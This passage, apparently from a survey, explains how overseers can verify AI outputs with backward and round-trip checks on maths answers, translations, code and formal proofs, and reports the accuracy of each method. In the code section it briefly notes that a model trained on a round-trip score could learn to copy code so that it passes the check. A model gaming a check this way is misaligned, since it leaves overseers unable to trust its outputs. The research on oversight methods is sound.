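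Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, divide the work in much the same way. A forward agent checks whether each step justifies the next. A backward agent starts from the final answer and checks whether the solution meets all the problem's conditions. Each agent plans its checks, runs Python code where that helps, and ends with a verdict of "True" or "False". The solution's score is the probability the model assigns to "True". Zhang and colleagues then trained one model to play both roles, rewarding verdicts that matched the known correctness of the solutions. This training uses anchors, unlike Weng and colleagues' method.

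When it chose among 128 solutions per problem, the trained verifier scored 79.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a 25.2-point lead over the best earlier model that scores a solution as a whole. That model scored 53.8%, but another of the same type in their results scored 55.4%, and a model that scores solutions step by step scored 70.2%. Qwen3-4B, the model they trained into the verifier, scored 72.4% as an ordinary judge, so the method and its training together added 6.6 points. The average length of a check rose from 2,560 to 8,349 tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that either agent alone was competitive and that the pair did best.

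### Scoring the reasoning

LEDOM scores a response by how probable it makes the question. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, keeps the question visible and instead scores how probable the reasoning is:

score = log q(reasoning | question, answer) / length of the reasoning.

Here q is a separate "inverse" model, trained to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer. When Korman trained it only on correct solutions, it tended to ignore the answer, probably because the answer is short compared with the reasoning. Korman therefore added a penalty that applies unless q assigns a higher probability, by a set margin, to reasoning that leads to right answers than to reasoning that leads to wrong ones. The inverse model needs known answers during training but not when it checks new ones.

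Korman tested the score on two tasks with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers to reach a target, such as making 44 from 2, 3, 7 and 10. On problems where 32 attempts included both right and wrong answers, selecting by the inverse score gave a right answer 96.9% of the time, against 75.3% for a majority vote. On GSM8K the figures were 76.5% and 75.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

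A likely reason, which Korman gives for a related result, is that a Countdown answer such as 3 × 10 + 2 × 7 shows most of its own solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. The method therefore worked best on the task where an overseer needs it least, since anyone can confirm in seconds that 3 × 10 + 2 × 7 is 44.

The GSM8K average also combines two opposite results. On problems where most attempts were wrong, the inverse score did better than the vote, picking a right answer 38.3% of the time compared with 19.3%. On problems where most attempts were right, it did worse, at 92.7% compared with 99.7%. An overseer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which kind of problem they have, so they can't use the inverse score only where it helps.

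### A backward score unrelated to correctness

*Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes ReFeri, a system for choosing among answers when the prompt contains a few worked examples. ReFeri also has a backward score, which measures how much a candidate answer helps a language model reproduce the answers to the worked examples. It does not involve recovering the original question. The score's correlation with correctness was at most 0.09 in either direction, so the score alone accounts for less than 1% of the variation in correctness.

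Lee and colleagues still found a use for it. If y is the question together with a candidate answer, and X is the set of worked examples, Bayes' theorem gives

log P(y) = log P(y | X) − [log P(X | y) − log P(X)].

ReFeri approximates the two parts on the right. The forward score, log P(y | X), measures how probable the candidate is after the worked examples. The backward score is the part in square brackets. ReFeri subtracts it, so a high value counts against a candidate.

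Subtracting the backward score can help because the forward score rewards imitation as well as good reasoning. An answer that copies the wording and layout of the worked examples looks probable even if it is wrong, and it also makes those examples easier to reproduce. Suppose a right answer has a forward score of −0.50 and a backward score of 0.05, while a wrong answer that copies the examples has −0.45 and 0.20. The wrong answer has the higher forward score, but after subtraction the right answer scores higher, at −0.55 against −0.65. For this to work, the backward score only has to track the imitation that distorts the forward score, not correctness.

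To test the explanation, Lee and colleagues pasted the answer to a worked example in front of a wrong candidate. Accuracy using the forward score alone fell from 45.3% to 33.3%, but with the subtraction it was 47.5%. The effect was much smaller on ordinary candidates. With answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the subtraction changed accuracy from 32.3% to 33.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and from 76.9% to 76.5% on a set of team-allocation puzzles. Picking at random would have scored 23.7% and 64.5%, so most of the gain over random picking came from the forward score.

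This doesn't count against DuPO, which recovers something quite different, but it does mean an overseer should find out what a "backward" check recovers before treating a high score as a good sign.

### How wrong answers pass and right ones fail

A wrong answer passes a masked check when the model recovers the hidden number without properly using the answer. Sometimes the number is easy to guess, as when a question hides the 7 in "the shop opens 7 days a week" and the model will probably output 7 whatever candidate answer it is given. The model may also have memorized the original problem from a textbook or a well-known test set. Or the text may state the number elsewhere, as it would if the theatre question hid the 10 but ended with "all ten customers paid in cash".

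A wrong answer can also pass because the backward step repeats the mistake that produced it. The model that answered 6 had mixed up adult and child tickets. If it makes the same mistake going backward, it treats the six "adult" tickets as the ones that cost 8 dollars. Those six cost 48 dollars, which leaves 48 of the 96 dollars for the other four, so the model calculates the hidden price as 12 dollars, matching the original question. Hiding the 8, the 10 or the 96 also produces a match, so the wrong answer gets a perfect score.

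Rebuilding the whole problem, as in *RCOT*, is more likely to expose this mix-up. If the written solution uses 8 dollars as the adult ticket price, the rebuilt question may swap the two prices. But the model that compares the questions could make the same mistake (see "Shared errors, and how to measure what a check is worth").

Right answers usually fail this check for other reasons. If we return to the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6, hide the 6, and add the right answer, 12, then 3, 6 and 12 all fit, so nobody can tell which one the question contained. Weng and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which someone works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and the question asks for their weekend pay. The Friday hours don't affect the answer, so nobody can recover them from it.

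The model may also be worse at the backward question than at the forward one. In one such failure, called the "reversal curse", a model that has learned a fact in one direction cannot use it in the other. For example, a model might correctly name the author of an obscure novel but fail to name the novel when given the author. An overseer who used the second question to check the answer to the first would then reject a right answer. This should happen less with masked maths problems, because they state the facts the model needs instead of relying on its memory.

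Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, note that two studies from 2024 found a reversal curse in maths problems as well. Their own tests of 20 open models, none of them near today's frontier, give a more mixed picture:

| Model and test | Original questions | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, GSM8K | 57.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, AIME 2024 | 56.8% | 37.5% |
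| Gemma3-12B, AIME 2025 | 14.3% | 46.4% |

The rise in the last row looks odd. Zhao and colleagues suggest that low starting scores and small problem sets partly explain such jumps. The hidden numbers may also be easier to guess than the contest answers, which would weaken the check. In any case, an overseer cannot assume that a model good at solving a problem is also good at running the backward check on it, or the reverse.

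### Building a usable backward question

Zhao and colleagues wanted new problems for testing and training models. Like an overseer, they needed backward questions that have exactly one answer and do not reveal it. Their system hides a number at random, adds the known answer as a fact, and has Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the result as a natural question. Gemini then checks the new question by either solving it, reporting that it has no unique answer, or reporting that the text reveals the hidden number. The system keeps the question only if Gemini's solution equals the hidden number, and otherwise tries again.

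These filters should reject the question about 4 and X, because three numbers fit, and the theatre question with "ten customers", because of the leak. They should accept the theatre question with the adult price hidden. They are less certain to reject the question about the shop that opens 7 days a week, because the number isn't in the text and a verifier that guesses 7 will match it.

Rewriting the problem also helps models answer the right question. If the system only adds a second question to the end of the original, the prompt contains two questions, and a model may answer the wrong one. On GSM8K, models gave the original answer to the reversed problem in 5.7% of cases when the second question was simply added, and in 1.4% when the problem was rewritten. In one case, a model correctly worked out that the new answer was −1, rejected this because a number of feet cannot be negative, and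 then argued for 20, the original answer. Fixed templates like FOBAR's avoid rewriting errors, but they may lead models to answer the wrong question more often.

An overseer cannot copy the procedure exactly, because it starts from the right answer. If the overseer builds a backward question from an unverified candidate answer and no single number fits, they cannot tell from this whether the candidate is wrong or they hid the wrong number.

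She and colleagues deal with this by comparing candidates. In preparing their training data, they sampled up to 32 answers to each problem and kept a backward question only if exactly one of the distinct answers recovered the hidden number. If the model can guess the number, several answers would tend to recover it, so this rule removes many of the bad questions. The rule seems to improve training, since the trained Qwen3-4B averaged 84.7% on three benchmarks with it and 79.3% without it.

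However, the rule doesn't check whether the one answer that passes is right. If every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong, the rule keeps a question only when a wrong answer has passed. If all the samples agree, there are no rival answers to use in testing whether the number is easy to guess.

An overseer with only one candidate can still run a control by asking the backward question again with a deliberately wrong answer or with no answer. In the theatre problem, if they replace the candidate with 5, a model that uses the answer properly will give an adult ticket price of 11.20 dollars. If it still gives 12, it is getting the number from somewhere else, and a match with the real candidate is not evidence that the candidate is correct. But the control would not expose the model that mixes up adult and child tickets. That model does use the answer, and since 5 adult tickets leave 5 child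 tickets, it would also give 11.20.

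## Translating a text there and back

With a round-trip translation, the overseer can check the whole text instead of one hidden number. People checked human translators this way long before language models existed, and researchers have argued for decades about how much a match between the original and the back-translation proves.

### From questionnaires to websites

Psychologists who compare cultures need a questionnaire to mean the same thing in every language. Typically one bilingual person translates it, and another, who has not seen the original, translates it back. The researchers compare the back-translation with the original, try the questionnaire on a few people and revise it. The foundational study, *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970), examined what affects translation quality and how to tell whether two versions are equivalent. Ninety-four bilinguals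 from the University of Guam, who between them spoke ten languages, translated or back-translated six essays.

When free online translators appeared in the late 1990s, their users adopted the check without its safeguards. The same program usually did both steps, and nobody tried the translation on readers. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) tested whether this version worked by putting four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free services and back. Somers scored both the forward translations and the round trips with BLEU, an automatic measure that counts the words and short phrases a text shares with a reference. If round trips indicated the quality of the forward translations, the two sets of scores should have risen and fallen together, but their correlation was −0.04. For two of the four texts, the service with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round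 trip. Another automatic measure gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers still considered too low to be useful.

Somers then compared three texts that were hard for the services to translate, including speeches from the European Parliament, with three easy ones: *Goldilocks*, Canadian weather forecasts and a tourist phrase book. The forward translations of the easy texts scored clearly higher, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six. A year later, van Zaanen and Zwarts also concluded in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation* that round trips are a poor way to evaluate translation systems.

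### How a round trip misleads

A program that returned every English sentence unchanged, in both directions, would get a perfect score without translating anything. The services that Somers tested had the same problem to a lesser degree. When they could not analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, and translating it back the same way recovered most of the original vocabulary. One sentence about a Russian court case came back from German containing the nonsensical phrase "that the courts it released have has cleans made", but it received a BLEU score of 0.59 because about two thirds of the original words had survived.

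Errors can also cancel out. Somers gives the example of "tit for tat", which one service turned into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat". It had treated "tit" as a bird and left "tat" untranslated. When it translated the result back into English, it returned the original phrase.

The same thing could happen to the supplier with the Finnish contract, and the Finnish would look normal. Suppose a delivery note tells the driver to arrive "at half eight", which in Britain means 8:30. A literal translation is "puoli kahdeksalta", which in Finnish means 7:30. Translating that literally back into English gives "at half eight" again, which matches the original word for word. But the buyer's staff, who read the Finnish, expect the lorry at 7:30 and wait an hour for it.

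The opposite error occurs when a good translation fails the check because the translation back is bad. In another of Somers's examples, a service translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, but translated it back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". The Italian word "selezioni" can be either the polite instruction "select" or the plural noun "selections", and the service used the noun when translating back. An overseer who read only English would have rejected a usable translation.

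Copying is the easiest of these problems to deal with. The overseer can run a language detector on the intermediate text, which would expose a program that returned English. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) also argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that modern neural systems do not copy in the way older ones did, citing a 2023 study by Zhuo and co-authors. But neither point helps with "half eight", where every word of the intermediate text is Finnish.

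### What happens when people do the scoring

Somers acknowledged that automatic scores might be part of the problem, since a sentence can score well for matching words even when it makes no sense. Aiken and Park (2010), in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, used a human rater instead. Their ten English passages ranged from a children's story to an essay on education in developing countries. A fluent Korean speaker and Google Translate each translated every passage into Korean. Google then translated both Korean versions into English, and an English speaker rated how understandable the results were, from 0 to 100.

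The ratings for the two routes correlated at 0.65, and Aiken and Park concluded that round trips predict one-way quality. But the "one-way" translation in their study goes from Korean into English. Nobody rated the Korean that Google produced, which is the text a Korean reader would see. Both routes also ended with Google translating the same passages into English, so a passage that was hard for Google to translate in that direction would have lowered both ratings. With only ten passages, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.91.

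They also compared rankings of 32 languages from three earlier studies. Finnish came fourth when students rated round trips from English. When other raters judged translations from Finnish into English, it came 24th in one study and 15th in another. The studies used different sentences, which may explain some of the gap, but a supplier who saw only the round-trip ranking would have been too optimistic about Finnish.

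### Ranking systems with Lost in Translation

Skorobogat and colleagues revived the method in April 2026 for a different purpose, to find out which language models work best in many languages. They argue that popular tests mostly measure mathematics and factual recall. Their benchmark, Lost in Translation, sends 200 English texts through eight sequences of four languages each, for a total of 1,600 samples. One sequence runs through Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish and Lithuanian before returning to English.

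A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the final English with the original. It deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one (such as a mistranslation that alters the meaning) and 25 for a critical one (such as a complete loss of meaning). A text passes if it scores at least 80. If the scale starts at 100, a text with four major errors can still pass, which would be far too lenient for a contract.

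The strongest evidence for the method is that its scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings on LMArena, a website where users judge the answers of competing models. Skorobogat and colleagues used simple round trips through seven widely spoken languages for this comparison, instead of the long sequences. They tested three models, each with and without extended reasoning. For these six systems, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings were identical except for two adjacent systems in swapped positions. Two established multilingual tests had correlations of −0.09 and −0.26 with the same ratings.

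That result is useful for choosing a system, but it is little help in judging a single translation. Suppose system A translates 90% of texts correctly and system B 70%, and that for both systems, 90% of correct translations and 80% of incorrect ones pass the round trip. A's pass rate is then 89% and B's is 87%, so averaging over enough texts ranks them correctly. But when one of B's translations passes, the probability that it is correct rises only from 70% to about 72%.

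Skorobogat and colleagues also built a 60-sentence test from constructions that traditionally cause trouble for round trips, such as idioms, words with several meanings, and sentences whose structure becomes clear only at the end. The test uses the same eight sequences, for 480 samples. On average, models passed 41% of these, compared with 53% on the main benchmark. Idioms were hardest, at 35%. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both tests (correlation 0.95), and Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that round trips with modern models "largely overcome the classical criticisms".

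The agreement between the rankings is weak support for this, because both tests score round trips, and a system whose errors tend to cancel would do well on both. The intermediate translations are better evidence, but Skorobogat and colleagues only inspected them by hand. They found that when a translation was awkward or too literal, the stronger models often carried the awkwardness back into English. This keeps a mistake visible if it changes the meaning, but it hides an overly literal translation of an idiom. If "it's raining cats and dogs" becomes a Finnish sentence about falling animals, a faithful translation back returns exactly the original English, while good Finnish would come back as "it's pouring".

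### Scoring the meaning with M-GATE

*M-GATE*, published in August 2026, scores each language separately, using a single round trip per language. The same model translates out and back in separate requests, so it cannot see the original during the backward step. For nearly every sentence, linguists wrote down the meaning that has to survive. Three small language models from different companies then score the returned English from 1 to 5. If "raining cats and dogs" comes back as "raining heavily", it gets full marks. This prevents some false alarms, since a good translation no longer loses points for different wording. But a word-for-word translation that came back as "raining cats and dogs" would presumably get full marks too.

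To check the automatic scores, three professional linguists scored 300 round trips in 12 languages. Their average scores correlated at 0.78 with the three models' average scores. Agreement was about 0.71 between individual linguists and about 0.65 between an individual model and an individual linguist. The linguists saw the same English texts as the models but not the intermediate translations, so the result supports only the comparison of English with English. *M-GATE* acknowledges that a model can pass by luck or by making errors that cancel out.

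M-GATE tested 133 candidate sentences in seven languages while looking for harder ones. Numbers, idioms and the difference between words like "must" and "should" mostly came back intact. The most consistent failure was losing who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". This kind of loss would matter to a supplier, because "the carrier must be notified" leaves unclear who must notify the carrier.

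The good result for "must" and "should" is harder to interpret, because the models may have translated the obligation correctly, or the backward step may have restored it, as happened with the model trained on farm-machinery manuals.

Translating a text back can also hide bad grammar. *M-GATE* includes a separate grammar test, and one of its sample sentences is "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen", which means "We were supposed to go to Thailand". The correct form of the last word is "Thaimaahan". Three of the five models used to select the test items accepted the sentence, and a translator would very likely produce the same English from either version. A contract could therefore come back in flawless English even if the Finnish contained mistakes that would embarrass the supplier. On the full set of grammar items, which linguists chose to be as hard as possible, the best model scored only 0.36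 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models did much better on ordinary mistakes, scoring 0.68 to 0.94.

As a guide to whether to accept a particular translation, neither benchmark replaces studies in which someone knew which translations were wrong, such as those of COVID-19 guidance and farm manuals. Modern systems probably produce fewer wrong translations than older ones, so the supplier can be more confident in a translation before checking it. That doesn't mean the check will catch a larger share of the remaining errors.

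### When nobody reads the other language

The supplier can always pay a Finnish reader. AI alignment researchers have considered a harder case, in which no such reader exists. Suppose a language model is trained on large amounts of English and Klingon, the language invented for *Star Trek*, but no text exists in both languages and nobody speaks both. The model learns to continue a passage fluently in either language. It has presumably learned a lot about what Klingon words mean in the process, so it ought to be able to translate. The problem is how to train it to use what it has learned when it translates.

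Human feedback doesn't work well here. A rater who doesn't know Klingon and sees two English versions of a Klingon sentence can only choose the one that sounds better, so training rewards plausible translations whether or not they are accurate. Another approach is to ask the model to complete the sentence "The researchers studied this phrase and concluded that it means..." But a good prediction of what researchers would write will include their mistakes, and may be worthless if they could not have worked out the phrase.

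Another option is a debate, in which two models argue for different translations and a person picks the winner. Suppose one model says that "qapla" means "great success" and the other says "minor success". The evidence is spread over thousands of passages, each of which favours one reading only slightly. To interpret any passage, the models have to agree on the other words in it, which may be just as disputed. They may also be unable to find the relevant passages, just as fluent speakers can rarely list the sentences that taught them a word.

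A round trip is no better, because it would accept any encoding that the model could reverse (see "When passing a check proves the answer right").

A more promising idea is to have a helper model explain Klingon to a person, who then tries to predict the next word of real Klingon text. The next word is known, so the predictions can be checked, and good explanations should make them more accurate. But a helper could also make them more accurate by simply telling the person the next word. To prevent this, the overseer needs a rule that favours helpers that explain what terms mean over helpers that pass on predictions. Nobody has a precise version of that rule, although a crude one might be good enough for translation.

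The same difficulty arises outside translation whenever a model has learned from data something that no person knows. If it predicts that a business plan will make money, based on patterns in millions of past cases, a person may be no better able to check that prediction than the rater who can't read Klingon is to check a Klingon translation.

### When plausible text is enough

Under some conditions, plausibility alone can identify the right translation. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, analyze two simplified cases with sperm whale calls in mind. They define the right translation as the one a mermaid fluent in both English and whale communication would give. Because no such translator exists, the method has to rely on a language model that estimates how plausible an English text is. In the model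 they used, "The calf nursed from its mother" was more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father".

The method considers many possible translators and picks the one that makes the translations most plausible overall:

best translator = the θ that minimises Σ log(1/ρ(f_θ(x)))

Here f_θ(x) is the English that translator θ gives for a recorded text x, ρ is the plausibility of that English, and the sum runs over all the recordings. A translator has to use the same rules for every text, so a wrong guess that makes one translation sensible will usually make others less sensible.

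Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with Welsh. The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd siarc eog" and "bwytaodd eog bennog". The English sentences state that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat mysidacea, which are small crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, so it should be "shark". That makes "eog" "salmon" and "bennog" "herring".

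Without "bwytaodd siarc siarc", the other two sentences could equally mean that sharks eat salmon and salmon eat herring, or that salmon eat herring and herring eat mysidacea. A dictionary based on the second reading gets every animal wrong but still translates both sentences into true statements.

With more facts, fewer wrong dictionaries fit. In the version of the theory that generalises this example, with at least 99% probability the chosen translator has an error rate of at most

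O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m) ).

The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. English has n things to talk about, and the other language has r. The average number of facts about each thing in English is d, and the number of recorded sentences is m. The agreement α runs from 0, when the facts in the two languages are unrelated, to 1, when they match completely. More recordings shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged. The first shrinks only if the languages agree more or have more facts per thing. If α halves, d must be four times as large to keep the first term the same. Because more facts per thing shrink the first term, Goldwasser and colleagues expect a complex communication system to be easier to translate than a simple one.

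Their other case assumes no grammar at all. It relies on the fact that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in any language. A wrong translator will sooner or later produce one of them and can be ruled out. The bound on the error rate is now

O( ln|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)) ),

where |Θ| is the number of translators under consideration, |T| is the number of different texts in the source language, and α is now the share of possible texts that are nonsense. Suppose ln|Θ| is 1,000, which corresponds to translators that take about 1,400 bits to describe, and α is 0.1. Ignoring the constant, a million recordings from a language with at least a million texts give a bound of 1%. If the animals have only 20,000 different texts, the bound is 50%, however long the researchers keep recording.

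The formula also shows what goes wrong with Klingon. The argument works only if the translators are simple compared with the language. A large language model is flexible enough to find a sensible English sentence for almost any input, so it would rarely produce the nonsense that would rule it out as a translator. Knowing that calves nurse, it might write that the calf nursed from its mother, whatever the whale had communicated. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a translator doesn't need such knowledge, and that translation systems typically have far fewer parameters than language models. An overseer could therefore keep the translator small and use the large model only to judge whether the translations are plausible.

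No one has shown that any of this works on real whales. The theorems assume that the right translator is among the candidates and that translation loses no information. The experiments used artificial languages, one of which described nine or ten things. The error rate depends on what a mermaid would have said, so nobody can measure it for a real whale translator.

An overseer could still look for signs of failure, for example by translating a recorded exchange one turn at a time, each in a separate session, and checking whether the English makes more sense in the original order than when shuffled. If the translator invented a plausible sentence for each turn, the original order should make no more sense than a shuffled one, because each sentence would be invented without any information about the previous turn. But a translator that swapped "mother" and "aunt" throughout could well pass.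 To catch that error, someone would have to observe the whales and see which one the calf swam to.

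## Round trips through code, formal statements and documents

In translation, a person or a model has to judge whether the returned text matches the original, and this judgement can be wrong. With code, formal statements and structured documents, a program can often make the comparison by running the returned code, proving two formulas equivalent or counting the entries in a ledger. This makes the scoring more reliable, but a language model still does the forward step and usually the backward step.

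### Describing code and writing it again

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, wanted to test models on ordinary software without paying people to write problems. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads a stretch of code in its file and describes it in at most 128 characters.
2. The description replaces the code, as a to-do comment.
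3. The model writes new code from the comment.
4. The project's existing tests run on the new version.

They collect three descriptions of each stretch, and the score is the share of attempts that pass the tests.

One of their examples is a Python function that keeps a list of recent items and counts how often each occurs. When the list is full, the function looks up the oldest item and lowers its count. Gemini Pro described this code three times. The first description left out the condition that the list must be full, the third was wrong, and the code written from each failed. The second said to "discard the oldest element", although the original code only looks at it. The code written from this slightly inaccurate description still behaved correctly and passed, because the list drops its oldest item automatically when the next one arrives.

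Across seven models, round-trip scores correlated at 0.96 with ordinary scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with human-written descriptions. The correlation was also 0.96 on a set of data-science problems. As with translation, these correlations support using round trips to rank models, but they don't give a false pass rate for individual descriptions.

A model could get a perfect score by copying the code instead of describing it, as it could in translation. Allamanis and colleagues think this is unlikely in models with ordinary training, but warn that it could arise naturally if developers trained a model on the score (see "What models learn when consistency is the training goal"). The 128-character limit prevents a model from copying long stretches, but the stretches in their test on open-source projects were 32 to 384 characters long, so the shorter ones would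 fit.

Allamanis and colleagues have already observed a milder form of copying, in which descriptions narrated the low-level operations instead of explaining the logic, more often for short stretches of code. For example, a model might describe "total = price * quantity * 1.24" as "set total to price times quantity times 1.24". Any competent model could regenerate the line from that description, but an overseer who can't read code would not learn that the 1.24 adds a sales tax, and so could not notice if the rate was out of date.

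In a control, the comment said only "TODO: Implement." The difference between the two scores shows how much the description helped. DeepSeekCoder, the best of the seven models on HumanEval, scored 40.2% with descriptions and about 10% without. The weakest, a small PaLM 2 model, scored 8.3% with descriptions and slightly higher without. This control detects cases where the surrounding code is enough to produce the answer. It does not detect descriptions that copy the code, because a copied line helps the backward step as much as any description could.

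### Longer chains of rewrites

*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) runs several round trips in a row, starting from a paragraph or program written by a language model. For translation, the model being tested translates the paragraph into French, Spanish and German, then translates each version back. It repeats this with each result, so three rounds give 27 final texts per paragraph. For programming, the model might replace a multiplication with repeated addition and then change it back. A script runs the original and final programs on the same 20 inputs and compares their outputs.

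Small losses can add up over repeated round trips. Llama-3.1-8B's translation score fell by 24.6% between one round trip and three, while Qwen-2.5-72B's fell by 1.9%. In programming, Llama-3.1-70B scored higher after three round trips than after two. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model may have repaired bugs from earlier steps, which would mean that a good final score can hide a faulty program from an earlier step.

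The scores agree well with rankings from the 2024 WMT translation competition, but some of that agreement depends on a single model. For Czech to Ukrainian, the correlation with one of the competition's quality measures is almost 1 across six models, but it falls to about 0.68 without Phi-3-Medium, which did far worse than the others on both measures. The ranking can also change with the model that wrote the starting texts. Llama-3.1-70B beat a smaller Llama model by 71.9 to 67.5 on paragraphs written by Qwen-2.5-72B, but lost to it by 30.8 to 61.7 on paragraphs written by Qwen-2.5-7B.

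The programming test doesn't require known correct outputs, so it takes little work to set up. But if the starting program has a bug, a model that preserves the bug exactly gets a perfect score.

### When the inverse is exact

In lossless compression, the backward step has exactly one right result. Run-length encoding, for example, turns "aaabb" into "a three times, b twice", and decoding this must return "aaabb". Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, gave 15 open models the code for four compression methods and asked them to work out its output without running it. The models had 1 billion to 33 billion parameters, making them much smaller than frontier models.

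Models were often better in one direction than the other. On arithmetic coding, which represents a whole text as one number between 0 and 1, QwQ-32B encoded 27.6% of texts correctly at least once in five tries, but decoded only 2.3%. On Huffman coding, which gives common characters shorter codes, no model encoded any text correctly, although QwQ-32B could sometimes decode one. Training QwQ-32B on worked examples raised its success rate on arithmetic coding to 78.6% for encoding, but only to 30.8% for decoding.

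When a program can do the backward step, an overseer should use it instead of a language model. QwQ-32B decoded correct arithmetic encodings in a single attempt only about 2% of the time, so an overseer who used it as a check would get a false alarm on almost every correct encoding. The decoding program takes a fraction of a second and recovers the text from every correct encoding.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

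A proof checker such as Lean can establish that a formal statement is true, but not that it means what its author intended. For example, a well-known theorem says that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning that there is an x such that, for every y, f(y) is at most f(x). If a model swaps the order and writes that for every y there is an x with f(y) at most f(x), the statement becomes trivial, and Lean would accept a one-line proof that sets x equal to y.

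*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) warns that someone could later cite such a trivial fact as a deep one. In its pilot study, 19% of a leading system's formal versions of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. *Sage* (2026) adds that a draft can drop an essential assumption and still compile.

Specialists checked the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis by hand. That is practical for one famous conjecture, but a model can produce thousands of formal statements in a day, so researchers have looked for checks that take less work.

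### Clover's agreement test

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks programs that come in three parts: the code, a plain-English comment describing what the code does, and formal annotations stating what the code requires and guarantees. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the annotations would require that the list not be empty, and guarantee that the result is at least as large as every number in the list and is itself in the list. Without the last condition, a program that always returned a billion would satisfy the annotations for most lists.

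Clover first uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to prove that the code satisfies the annotations. In each of five further checks, GPT-4 rebuilds one part from another, and the system compares the result with the original. A program passes only if all six checks succeed. The table shows the results of one run on 60 textbook programs and deliberately damaged versions of them.

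| Check | How the system compares | Correct programs accepted | Wrong comment caught | Wrong code and annotations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code satisfies annotations | Dafny proof | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Annotations to code | Five test inputs | 88% | 12% | 55% |
| Comment to annotations | Dafny proof | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Annotations to comment | GPT-4 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Code to comment | GPT-4 | 97% | 95% | 72% |
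| Comment to code | Five test inputs | 82% | 65% | 97% |

The first check, which relies on the proof alone, caught none of the damaged programs because they all still satisfied their annotations. The third check was the most effective. In it, GPT-4 writes new annotations from the comment, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the originals. Sun and colleagues found that when GPT-4 judged comments, it noticed contradictions but often missed added or omitted information.

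Together, the six checks accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 damaged ones. Allowing each check ten tries raised the number of correct programs accepted to 52, or 87%, still with no false passes. If the damaged programs were independent of one another, this would put the false pass rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. But they are four variants of each of the 60 correct programs, so a bound of about 5% is safer. Even with that bound, a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 18 and raises a 60% prior to about 96%, which is much better than any of the translation checks.

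Clover also found real mistakes in a dataset that other researchers had translated by hand. Of the 33 suitable programs, it accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected nine, six of which were wrong. In several of those six, the comment allowed a list to be empty but the annotations did not.

Some of Clover's success against damaged programs may be luck, however. In one group, Sun and colleagues weakened the comment and the annotations in the same way, so the two still agreed. The comment-to-annotations check should have accepted these programs, but it rejected 73% of them because GPT-4 often failed to rebuild the annotations. When GPT-4 had ten tries, the check rejected 50%. A better model would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, so the other checks would have to catch more of the damaged programs.

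Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that if the code, comment and annotations all omit the same special case, no check will find the omission. For example, all three could leave out ties in a program that picks an auction winner. They would still match each other, so the checks would pass even though nobody had decided who should win a tie.

### Reading the formal statement blind

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check. One model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the original requirement, and another decides whether the translation and the requirement mean the same thing. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the formal statement specified removing the last. The first model correctly reported that the result contained "all elements except the last one", which made the mistake obvious. A model that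 had already read the requirement might have missed the mistake because it expected the two to match.

To measure this, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. They created wrong statements by, for example, changing a number or replacing "for every" with "there exists". They also rewrote about a third of the statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation, so a judge can't score well just by spotting edited statements.

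They compared the blind method with a single model that sees the requirement and formal statement together. Both methods had the same list of harmless rewrites. The blind method had the higher average accuracy in all four languages, by 4.2 to 6.0 points. This average gives equal weight to accepting right statements and rejecting wrong ones. For an overseer deciding how much to trust a pass, the two need separating, and for Lean and Dafny the reported results allow this:

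| | Right statements that pass | Wrong statements that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, direct comparison | 70.5% | 4.1% | 17 |
| Lean, blind translation | 87.4% | 11.6% | 7.5 |
| Dafny, direct comparison | 85.6% | 7.7% | 11 |
| Dafny, blind translation | 91.7% | 5.5% | 17 |

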